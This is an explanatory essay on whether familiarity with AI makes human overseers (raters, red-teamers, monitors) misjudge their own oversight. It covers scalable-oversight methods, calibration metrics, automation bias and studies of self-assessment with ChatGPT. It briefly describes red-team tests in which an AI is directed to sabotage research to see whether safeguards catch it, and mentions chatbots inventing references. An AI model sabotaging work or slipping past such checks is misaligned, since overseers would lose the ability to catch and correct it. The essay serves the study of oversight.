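# Does familiarity with AI make human overseers worse judges of their own oversight?

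## Overseers, AI familiarity and the calibration of confidence

Overseers of artificial intelligence judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. Some score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train on the scores, some try to provoke a model into misbehaving before its release, and some read code an AI agent has written before it goes into a product. They also have to judge, usually without putting it into words, how reliable their own checking is. People who know a great deal about AI, or who use it all day, might be better or worse at that self-assessment, and which is true for whom is an empirical question.

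The question matters now because the people who supervise AI most closely are often its heaviest users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The company did not define "contribution", so the figure could refer to lines or to whole sets of changes. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), the prospectus describes engineers who increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work where they once wrote code line by line, and Anthropic counts itself among the most intensive users of its own technology. Oversight is therefore a growing part of an engineer's job there.

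How closely such engineers review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes staff at AI laboratories to support its proposal to audit what staff understand. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Remarks from a few people don't show how common the experience is. But both speakers seem well aware of how little they check or follow. A person can check poorly without misjudging how well they check, and the reverse is also possible.

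### Raters, red-teamers and monitors

Raters score outputs for training or evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict such choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore learn to repeat a rater's mistakes. Supervision can take other forms, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques.

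Red-teamers search for failures, for example by writing prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions, or by putting a temptation in an agent's working environment to see whether the agent acts on it. They can also test the oversight itself. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the safeguards in use would catch it. As Bodkin and colleagues read the proposal, it mainly tests automated safeguards and provides little information about the understanding of the humans involved.

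Monitors watch a deployed system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this job in industrial control rooms, where the operator checks that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, calls a more experienced operator or takes over. An engineer with a coding agent both monitors the agent while it runs and rates the finished change.

All this assumes that the person can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Researchers stress different sides of the problem. Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to train a system well with limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues are concerned with systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), discuss protocols that let a weaker system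 reliably supervise a stronger one.

In debate, the best known of these methods, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges whose arguments hold up. In recursive reward modelling, people train models that help them evaluate more capable models, then repeat the process. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this is meant to break a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that a person can supervise. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the three methods for agents in everyday use, because the support for debate is mostly theoretical and the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where many steps have a checkable answer. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human reviewers long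 before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### The verdict and the confidence in it

Judging whether an output is sound is a different task from estimating how likely that judgment is to be right. The estimate requires different evidence, such as how much of the material the overseer read, how well she knows the subject, and how often her similar judgments have been wrong. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's answers outside her specialty may misjudge many of them and still know which ones to pass to a colleague.

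The most obvious use of that probability is to decide which cases to pass on. Hardly any organisation has the resources to check everything twice, so the cases that get a second look are the ones the overseer doubts. The operator Bainbridge describes can call someone more experienced only if he notices that he needs to.

Confidence also serves to weight votes when several raters judge the same output. Suppose that three raters work independently, each is right 70% of the time, and sound and unsound outputs are equally common. If two say "sound" and one says "unsound", the majority has a 70% chance of being right. Now suppose the two accurately report 70% confidence, but the dissenter claims 90%. The usual way to combine independent judgements is to multiply their odds. A confidence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so the two together give odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, for "sound". The dissenter's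 90% gives higher odds, 9 to 1, for "unsound". The dissenter's overconfidence therefore changes the pooled verdict to "unsound", which has a 30% chance of being right, even though all three raters are as accurate as before.

An overseer's confidence in her tests also affects when she decides to stop testing. Suppose a red-teamer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a certain dangerous flaw, and believes her tests would expose it nine times out of ten. If she runs them and finds nothing, she should put the remaining risk at about 2%. But if her tests would expose the flaw only half the time, the remaining risk is 11%, and someone who knew that might not consider the model safe to release, even if she did.

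The same decision is central to sandwiching, the main experimental design for scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues take from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The task is one on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they "are convinced" that it performs well. The experts examine the result only after that. The participants aim both to do the task reliably and to build "justified confidence" that they are doing so. In the long run the researchers hope to do without the experts, because for some future systems there will be none, and overseers will then have to judge their own reliability correctly the first time.

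### Knowledge of AI, experience with tools, skill in the task

Familiarity with AI can mean AI knowledge, which is understanding how the systems work, or tool experience, which is how much and how long a person has used AI tools. AI knowledge can be self-reported or tested. Domain skill is competence in the task the overseer is checking, such as programming or medicine. It is not part of AI familiarity, though people often speak as if it were.

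A person can have expertise in a field, technical knowledge of AI or experience using AI without having the other two. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may never have used a chatbot. A machine-learning researcher may be able to explain how a network processes an X-ray image but be unable to read one. Someone in marketing may have used ChatGPT daily for three years without knowing how it was trained. Even with a single machine, knowing how it works is different from having experience using it. Bainbridge argued that an operator's knowledge of a process develops only through use and through feedback about its effectiveness, and that people taught it as classroom theory without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

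In the population, however, knowledge of AI, use of AI and domain skill are correlated. A professional programmer is likely to know more about AI than average and to use it more, as well as being able to program. If programmers turned out to be well calibrated when they review an agent's code, that would be weak evidence for AI courses, because their programming skill could explain the whole result. Similarly, overconfidence among enthusiasts with little domain skill would not show that their knowledge of how models work was to blame. A study that puts everyone on one scale from "novice" to "AI expert" can't separate these cases. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, so that a study finds no relation when there are two.

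The remedies also differ. An employer can teach AI knowledge in a few days, but domain skill takes years to develop, so employers mostly have to hire people who already have it. Tool experience builds up through use, whether or not it is wanted.

### Measuring whether confidence fits

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are correct. For example, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is correct on about 70% of them (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). Overestimation, a cruder measure, is average confidence minus actual accuracy.

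Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones. People can be good at discrimination and poor at calibration, or the reverse. According to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, people's high confidence usually goes with correct answers, but their confidence still exceeds their accuracy.

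The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a person's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right verdict of theirs than for a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Confident errors raise the score more than hesitant ones. A wrong verdict at 90% adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.25 for a wrong verdict at 50%.

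Two raters, A and B, each judge 100 outputs and get 70 right. A reports 90% confidence in every verdict. B reports 90% confidence in 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right.

A's overestimation is 90 minus 70, or 20 points. Since A's confidence never varies, every comparison between a right and a wrong verdict is a tie, and the AUC is 0.5. The Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100, or 0.25, the same score A would have got by saying 50% every time.

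B's average confidence is 70% and 70 of B's 100 verdicts are right, so B's overestimation is zero. Pairing each right verdict with each wrong one gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them. Another 850 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half, which adds 425. The AUC is 1,550 / 2,100, or about 0.74. The Brier score is (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.17.

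Two more raters, C and D, also get 70 out of 100 verdicts right, and they help show what each number measures. C reports 70% confidence every time. D uses the same two confidence levels as B but with the success rates swapped, so D is right on 25 of the 50 confident verdicts and 45 of the 50 doubtful ones.

| Rater | Overestimation | AUC | Brier score | Errors found by rechecking the least confident half |
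|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 | 15 of 30, on average |
| B: doubts the right cases | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 25 of 30 |
| C: always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 15 of 30, on average |
| D: doubts the wrong cases | 0 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 5 of 30 |

The last column assumes that rechecking a verdict always reveals any error in it. If an organisation can recheck half the work, B's doubts are very useful for choosing which half. A's and C's confidence is no more useful than choosing at random. Relying on D's confidence is worse than choosing at random, even though D's overestimation is zero, which is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only overestimation.

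C also helps separate the components of the Brier score. Someone who is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence every time scores 0.21. A scores 0.04 worse than that by overstating their confidence by 0.20 (0.20 squared is 0.04), and B scores 0.04 better by telling strong verdicts from weak ones. A could reach 0.21 by learning only their own average accuracy. To reach 0.17, A would have to learn which cases to doubt, which probably takes some insight into the material or into how the system fails.

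### Complacency, automation bias and the Dunning–Kruger effect

Worries about overconfident overseers are older than language models. They draw on two bodies of research that people tend to confuse, one on attention to machines and the other on how well people judge their own skill.

Bainbridge started from the irony that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human, including the job of watching the automation. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She wrote that operators also will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log helps less than one would hope, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills operators would need in an emergency also fade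 from disuse. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Later researchers named these lapses complacency, a failure to watch automation closely enough, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and traced both effects largely to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome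 complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

That is a strong warning against relying on experienced people, but experts may still be less affected than novices. The review also predates chatbots and coding agents by more than a decade. Measures short of redesigning the machine may help after all. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

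Both effects concern checking, and they lower the quality of verdicts. Whether they also damage calibration depends on whether the overseer's confidence falls too. An engineer who skims a long change late in the day and tells her team "I only skimmed this" has been complacent but is still well calibrated.

The Dunning–Kruger effect is directly about self-assessment. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills needed to do something well are often the same skills needed to judge whether it has been done well. Noticing an ungrammatical sentence, for example, takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. In their first study, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated 30 jokes, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then ranked their own ability to recognise what is funny. Those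 in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th, while those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. In a later study, training in logic helped weak performers see how limited their ability had been.

There is still dispute over how much of this pattern is psychology and how much is statistics. The raw scores are also less dramatic than the percentiles. On the logic test, according to Scientific American, the bottom quarter got 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter got 17, while both groups guessed they had got about 14.

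People often invoke the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why AI enthusiasts overrate themselves. But Kruger and Dunning's argument implies the opposite for anyone whose familiarity amounts to real skill, because they hold that competence brings self-knowledge. Koch thinks the popular version fails for a different reason. A novice who writes an essay without tools has at least a chance to notice that it reads like a novice's work, but with AI help the novice can hand in something that looks like an expert's. Koch proposes that people then judge themselves by the output, so that output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability, which used to move roughly together, become less closely related. This model is based on a reading of other people's experiments, and much of its evidence comes from people who do tasks with AI help. Overseers check work they may not have helped produce,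 and it isn't obvious that seeing good output inflates their self-assessment in the same way.

### What familiarity could do

The hopeful prediction is that familiarity teaches people where AI systems fail. Someone who has often caught a chatbot inventing references would check the next one. AI knowledge might do the same with less exposure, because a person who understands that a language model produces likely text has reason to suspect a reference that looks exactly right. Research on other skills, cited by Kruger and Dunning, found that novice tennis players were worse than experts at telling whether their shots had succeeded, and that novice chess players were worse at predicting how many times they would need to look at a position before they could reproduce it. If overseeing AI is a similar skill, practice should make overseers behave more like B, with doubts in the right places.

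The pessimistic prediction is that familiarity gives overseers unwarranted confidence in their own oversight. Suppose 95% of an agent's changes to a program are sound. An engineer who approves all of them unread will be right 95% of the time. She will have found none of the flaws, but her record will look like a careful reviewer's to her manager and quite possibly to herself. Months of uneventful use are evidence that the agent is good, but it is easy to mistake them for evidence that her review adds something. If her skills also fade, as Bainbridge described, she may become less able to check the agent's work while growing more confident that she can.

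Whether experience with AI makes overseers better judges of their own oversight seems to depend largely on feedback. A programmer sees failing tests and crashes, though these reveal only some flaws. A red-teamer knows which failures she found, but learns of those she missed only if someone else finds them later. A rater who submits hundreds of scores may never hear which were wrong. The same amount of experience would therefore probably help these people to different degrees, and improvement seems most plausible for the programmer.

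Both predictions can also be true of one person. Suppose that after a year of heavy use, an overseer's accuracy has risen from 70% to 80% and her average confidence from 70% to 95%. Her verdicts have improved, but her overestimation has grown from zero to 15 points. Her AUC may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, because it depends on which verdicts she is surest of, not on how sure she is overall.

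## AI literacy and self-assessment in a law-school reasoning test

The claim that knowing about AI makes people overrate themselves rests mostly on one pair of experiments. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked people to solve logic problems with ChatGPT and then guess how many they had got right. On average people guessed too high, and those who rated their technical understanding of AI highest tended to overestimate by more. In Aalto University's press release on the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

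*Computers in Human Behavior* later published the study as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Its abstract, which Neuroscience News prints in full in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, gives the same sample sizes and the same two main results as the preprint. Participants scored three points higher than earlier test-takers without AI, and they overestimated their performance by four points. The finer details, including every correlation with AI literacy, come from the preprint.

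### Twenty problems with ChatGPT alongside

Study 1 used 20 multiple-choice problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. The problems require careful reading and logic but no knowledge of law. The 246 participants, all US residents, saw each problem on the left of the screen and a ChatGPT window running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the right. They had to send at least one message per problem, and they could use a button to copy the whole problem and then paste it into the chat. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider that ran from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated their total score.

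Participants got 12.98 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5 that the abstract rounds up to four. Jansen and colleagues had earlier tested 3,543 people on the same problems without AI, and those people averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. So the participants did much better than people working without AI, but slightly worse than if they had copied ChatGPT's answer every time.

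Participants also overrated ChatGPT. When asked afterwards how many problems it would have solved alone, they said 17.74 on average, about four too many. That average is a little unreliable, because the answers vary too much for a scale that stops at 20, so some people must have typed larger numbers. But two of the four performance groups show no sign of such entries, and they averaged 17.7 and 18.0. Much of participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves may therefore be overconfidence in ChatGPT. An overseer who overrates the model could correct that by learning its error rate, while one who overrates their own checking has to learn which errors they miss.

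Participants' slider ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly. Average confidence was 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was right, or tended to be higher on wrong answers.

Most participants don't seem to have checked much. Based on how participants described their use of ChatGPT, Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% as relying on it heavily and 22% as using it only to verify answers they had worked out themselves. The second group behaved most like careful overseers, but the preprint's group scores can't show whether they judged their own performance more accurately, because those scores don't average out to the score of the whole sample.

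### What the literacy scale asks

At the end of the session, participants filled in the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, or SNAIL. It has 31 statements about what a person knows or can do, which participants rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2024) describe its three parts in *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI*. Technical understanding has 14 statements, on topics such as basic machine-learning methods and the difference between narrow and strong AI. Critical appraisal has 10, on privacy, ethics, risks and weaknesses. Practical application has 7, including whether the person can give examples of AI from daily life.

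According to *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, the scale's developers started from a survey of experts and then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to arrive at the three parts. But the scale doesn't test what people know or can do. A person who strongly agrees that they can explain how machine learning works gets the full seven points whether or not they can.

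Laupichler and colleagues anticipated this when they gave the scale to students at two German medical schools. They included a false item, "I consider myself among the top 10 AI researchers in the world", and excluded seven people who at least partly agreed with it.

Under the earlier distinction, technical understanding on this scale is self-reported AI knowledge. Practical application is closer to everyday acquaintance with AI, but it doesn't record how much or how long a person has used AI tools, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about tool experience. They also didn't compare the public with specialists. The average technical understanding score was 3.83, just below the middle of the scale, and "higher AI literacy" here means agreeing more than other members of the public with statements about machine learning.

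### How large the link is

Study 2 repeated the procedure with 245 people using ChatGPT and added a group of 207 who worked without it. The table shows how the parts of SNAIL correlate with the other measures in the two ChatGPT groups. Study 1's values come before the slash and Study 2's after it. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and in samples of this size, one more than about 0.13 from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

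| | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | .21 / .20 | .10 / .14 | .05 / .09 |
| Estimated score | .17 / .18 | .14 / .21 | .10 / .19 |
| Actual score | −.06 / −.04 | .06 / .08 | .06 / .12 |
| Average confidence | .13 / .21 | .25 / .14 | .24 / .22 |
| AUC | −.10 / −.21 | .03 / −.12 | .05 / −.15 |

The link between technical understanding and overestimation is almost the same in both samples, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the average overestimate. In Study 1, participants overestimated by an average of 3.5 problems out of 20, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) of about 3.9. Multiplying that standard deviation by the correlation of 0.21 gives about 0.8 of a problem. A person whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation above average (1.6 points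 on the seven-point scale) would therefore be expected to overestimate by about 4.3 problems. In Study 2, people differed less, and the same calculation gives about 0.7 of a problem.

Most of the difference comes from people's estimates of their own scores. In Study 1, an increase of one standard deviation in technical understanding was associated with an estimate about 0.6 of a problem higher and a score about 0.2 of a problem lower, though the difference in scores was too small to distinguish from zero. People who said they understood AI thought they had done better on this test, but they were no better at using AI on it and not clearly worse.

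The correlation with AUC matters more for oversight, because it concerns which cases a person doubts, but it has had less attention. Technical understanding was not significantly correlated with AUC in Study 1 (−.10). The correlation was significant in Study 2 (−.21), where people who claimed more technical understanding were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues write only that the correlations in Study 2 resembled those in Study 1, and don't discuss this one. The two values are close enough to be the same effect measured twice, in which case the best guess is their average, about −.16.

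Confident people may push the slider close to its end and leave themselves no room to show differences, but this seems to explain only a small part of the link between technical understanding and lower AUC. In Study 2, higher average confidence was related to a lower AUC (−.23), but controlling for it reduces the link only from −.21 to about −.17. Each person's AUC is noisy because it comes from just 20 answers, so the finding needs replicating. Still, it is the best evidence in the two studies for the pessimistic prediction.

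### Does knowledge cause the overestimation?

The study's design can't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Welsch's phrase "brings more overconfidence" suggests it does. One reason is that participants completed the AI literacy scale last. Someone who has just spent 40 minutes with ChatGPT and believes the session went well may feel more knowledgeable about AI as a result, in which case the overconfidence came first.

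A larger difficulty is that some people rate themselves highly on everything. Such a person would tick "strongly agree" on a literacy scale and guess that they scored 18 out of 20, so the two answers would be correlated even if AI had nothing to do with it. The obvious check is whether SNAIL scores predict overestimation among people who solve the problems without AI. Study 2 had such a group, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't give it the scale.

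The table contains some evidence against this explanation. If a general habit of high self-rating explained the result, all three parts of the scale should be related to overestimation. But practical application had almost no relation to overestimation, and the difference between it and technical understanding is larger than chance would easily produce. Technical claims may still be the easiest to inflate. Most people can name some AI they meet in daily life. Claiming to understand machine-learning methods without having studied them takes more self-assurance, which would also raise people's guesses at their own scores.

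The published data might help to decide between these explanations. Participants in Study 1 also estimated how many problems they would have solved without AI, and said 11.6 on average. The habit explanation becomes more likely if participants with more technical understanding gave higher estimates here too. If technical understanding predicts only the estimate with ChatGPT, beliefs about AI are the more likely cause. The preprint reports neither correlation.

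Liking AI is another possible explanation. Laupichler and colleagues found a strong correlation between the medical students' self-rated literacy and positive attitudes towards AI. People who like AI may rate their knowledge highly and also expect ChatGPT to be right, even if the knowledge itself has no effect.

Secondary accounts have claimed more than the data support. RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) reproduces a table of problems and remedies, adapted from the published article, that includes a row on AI-literate users' tendency to rely on AI outputs and trust them too much. The preprint's version of the table lacks this row, and the preprint reports no correlation between literacy and reliance. Over-trust is a reasonable guess at the mechanism, but the correlations between literacy and self-estimates don't establish it.

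### The group without AI

Study 2 provides the clearest correction to the popular version of this research. In it, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay to participants whose estimates came close to their real scores, in case people in Study 1 had not bothered to think about their estimates.

| Study 2 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
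| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimation | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean AUC | .62 | .61 |

ChatGPT raised participants' scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of their own scores by 3.5, so they overestimated by about the same amount with it as without it. They were also equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in both cases. The promise of money did not remove the overestimation in either group.

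The comparison in Study 2 is imperfect because the two groups may have differed in care or motivation after exclusions. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group, then excluded 43 from the unaided group and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. Study 2 still offers a better comparison than Study 1, which compared ChatGPT users with different people tested years earlier. The preprint's statement that self-assessment bias doubled with AI comes from Study 1. In Study 2, the estimated bias was, if anything, slightly larger without AI, as the researchers acknowledge.

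Press coverage left out that participants who worked without AI overestimated themselves just as much as those who used it. Aalto University's release mentions that half the participants worked without AI but not how they judged themselves. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes the unaided group but not its overestimation, and reports that using AI can improve performance while "distorting" people's ability to assess it. A reader would conclude that ChatGPT causes the overestimation. Finding it equally in both groups suggests that these logic problems cause it, or that people overrate themselves on such tests whatever help they have.

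### A "reverse Dunning–Kruger effect"

Both the university and Neuroscience News announced that AI reverses the Dunning–Kruger effect. This runs together two separate results.

Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how people's skill at the task relates to their estimates of their own scores. Each person has a skill θ, and the share of problems they get right is Φ(θ), where Φ is a standard formula that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The share they *think* they got right is Φ((θ + b) / σ). The bias b raises everybody's estimate, and the noise σ measures how little people know about their own skill. When σ is above 1, estimates are closer together, so weak performers guess far too high and strong ones don't. This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

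In Study 1, the model's estimates were b = 0.23 and σ (noise) = 1.78 for the older unaided sample, and b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for ChatGPT users. With the unaided values, a person who gets about 6 of the 20 problems right would guess about 9, and one who gets about 14 right would guess about 13. With the ChatGPT values, the weaker person would guess between 9 and 10 and the stronger between 16 and 17, so both would be roughly three problems too high. This is what the researchers mean when they write that the effect "ceased to exist". In Study 2, the noise was again lower with ChatGPT (1.13) than without it (1.53).

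Dolan writes that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, but in the raw data from Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest by 1.7. Some of that gap is an artefact of subtracting a score from an estimate, which is why the researchers used a model. Even so, "disappeared" is a more accurate description of a parameter in the model than of the participants.

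The other result, the correlation between AI literacy and overestimation, can't be a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect, because that effect relates self-assessment to skill in the task. Self-rated AI literacy had no relation to scores on the logic problems, so the AI-literate participants' overestimation doesn't show how strong performers judge themselves.

### Saying you understand AI and understanding it

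Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overrate their AI literacy, which is the Dunning–Kruger argument applied to their own questionnaire. How far self-ratings depart from real knowledge is something researchers can measure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan both a self-rating scale and a multiple-choice test, built on the same account of what AI literacy includes. One question asked which of four classroom tasks suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. (The answer is brainstorming new ideas.)

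The teachers' ratings of their own AI knowledge were a weak guide to what they knew. Correlations between the four parts of the self-rating and the three parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Short tests are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but the usual correction for this raises the highest value only to about .32.

The .24 correlation between self-rated AI literacy and tested knowledge was not measured with SNAIL or among American adults on a survey site, so it may not apply exactly to the law-school experiments. If it is even roughly right, though, those experiments leave open the effect of real AI knowledge. If self-rated literacy also correlates at .21 with overestimation, the two figures are compatible with almost any relation between tested knowledge and overestimation, including a strongly negative one. People who truly understand language models could be the best judges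 of their own work with them, and these studies would not have shown it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 186 teachers who had some previous AI-literacy training with 102 who had none, and sorted each group statistically into three profiles. Among the trained teachers, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below on the test, 38 rated themselves low but had average scores, and 73 had high ratings and fairly strong scores. Among the untrained teachers, 30 had low ratings and low scores, 33 had average ratings and slightly weaker scores, and 39 had high ratings and high scores.

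This finding is hard to interpret. In their results, the researchers say that overestimation appeared only among trained teachers, but in their discussion they say it was milder among trained teachers than among untrained ones. Both can't be true. The researchers also sorted teachers by comparing them with each other, not with a fixed standard, so "overestimation" means ranking higher on the ratings than on the test. And teachers who had sought out training may have differed from the rest beforehand. Finding out whether literacy courses improve self-assessment would take experiments that assign people to them.

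### Decoupling

Koch uses the law-school experiments as his main evidence for an account of AI and self-assessment that he calls "metacognitive decoupling". He sets three conditions for it: output improves much more than understanding, self-assessment rises along with output, and calibration gets worse or does not improve.

Study 2 meets the second condition almost exactly, since estimates and scores rose together. It meets the third only because that condition includes the words "fails to improve". It doesn't address the first, because nobody took a further test without ChatGPT to show what they had understood. According to the caption of the diagram Koch uses to illustrate the study, the gap between actual and self-assessed performance widens with AI, but it didn't in Study 2.

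Koch's model may still be right about other situations. It predicts that people with independent signals of their competence, such as expertise in the subject or outside feedback, will resist the effect. The LSAT participants had neither, since hardly any had taken the exam and they received no scores during the test. An overseer has both if she reviews code in a language she knows well, with tests that fail when the code is wrong. AI literacy is not part of Koch's three conditions, and he leaves the literacy correlation out of his summary of the experiments.

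### When the advice is wrong on purpose

A different set of experiments brought the subject back into the news in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when people had access to AI, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The paper behind the story, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total.

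Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. To make the AI's advice wrong, the researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered incorrectly. This lets them rule out that people followed the advice because it was sensible to do so, but it also means that the fall in accuracy doesn't estimate the general effect of AI advice. Newer models they tested on the same questions were often right.

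The accuracy figures in the news pool the conditions without a reward for correct answers across several experiments, but only Study 2 measured confidence. In that study, without the reward, people who had no AI were right 28% of the time and reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100. People with AI available were right 10% of the time and reported an average confidence of 75.9. Overestimation was about 2 points without AI and about 66 points with it.

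In the law-school test, by contrast, AI left overestimation unchanged, but the two results are compatible. The LSAT participants using ChatGPT estimated that they had got 83% to 86% of the problems right, and the film participants given bad advice reported 76% confidence. Stated confidence was high in both cases, although the advice was right about two-thirds of the time in the LSAT test and almost never in the film test. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differed. But it suggests that people's confidence depends more on having a fluent answer than on how good the answer is, and that how badly they overestimate depends mainly on how good the model is. People who gave the same estimates with a model that got all 20 LSAT problems right would be underconfident.

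The experiments also measured how often people declined to answer a question, which is close to an overseer's decision to pass a case on. Without AI, and with no money at stake, people declined between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined between 1% and 6%. Whether they had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically made little difference. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and taking ten cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less and raised their accuracy when AI was available to between 14% and 17%. Even then, they declined at most 8% of the questions.

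Marcoccia and colleagues recorded neither participants' AI knowledge nor their tool experience, so the experiments can't show whether people who know AI well would have done better. The researchers name AI literacy as a subject for future work. Someone who knows that language models tend to invent details missing from their training text would have had good reason to distrust an answer about a cartoon turtle, so this task is a promising way to test the hopeful prediction.

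### The nearest thing to a replication

No one seems to have directly repeated the law-school experiments with the literacy scale in both groups. In the closest study, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched 18 short videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and judged which were which. They were right 62.5% of the time and, on average, well calibrated. They expected to get 62% right, and their confidence in individual verdicts averaged 64%. However, they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points.

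People who rated their AI literacy higher were more overconfident on all three of these measures, as were people who used AI tools more often. This extends the pattern to a new task and, for the first time here, to experience with AI tools. The study is also relevant to the missing control group because nobody in it had AI help. If self-rated literacy goes with overconfidence even when people work alone, relying on ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, and a general habit of rating oneself highly looks more plausible.

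The literacy result is weaker than it sounds. Xue and colleagues measured literacy with three items about detecting AI-generated content, then compared it with people's confidence that they could detect such content. These measures are nearly the same, so they are bound to be related. The tool-use result doesn't have this problem, but people reported their own use and weren't assigned it. The task is also a little closer to an overseer's because people judged material they hadn't produced, though they judged its source, not its quality. Separating the explanations would require a version of the law-school test that gives everyone, with and without ChatGPT, both the literacy scale and a real test of AI knowledge before the first problem.

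## AI background and deference to machine advice, from the public to data scientists

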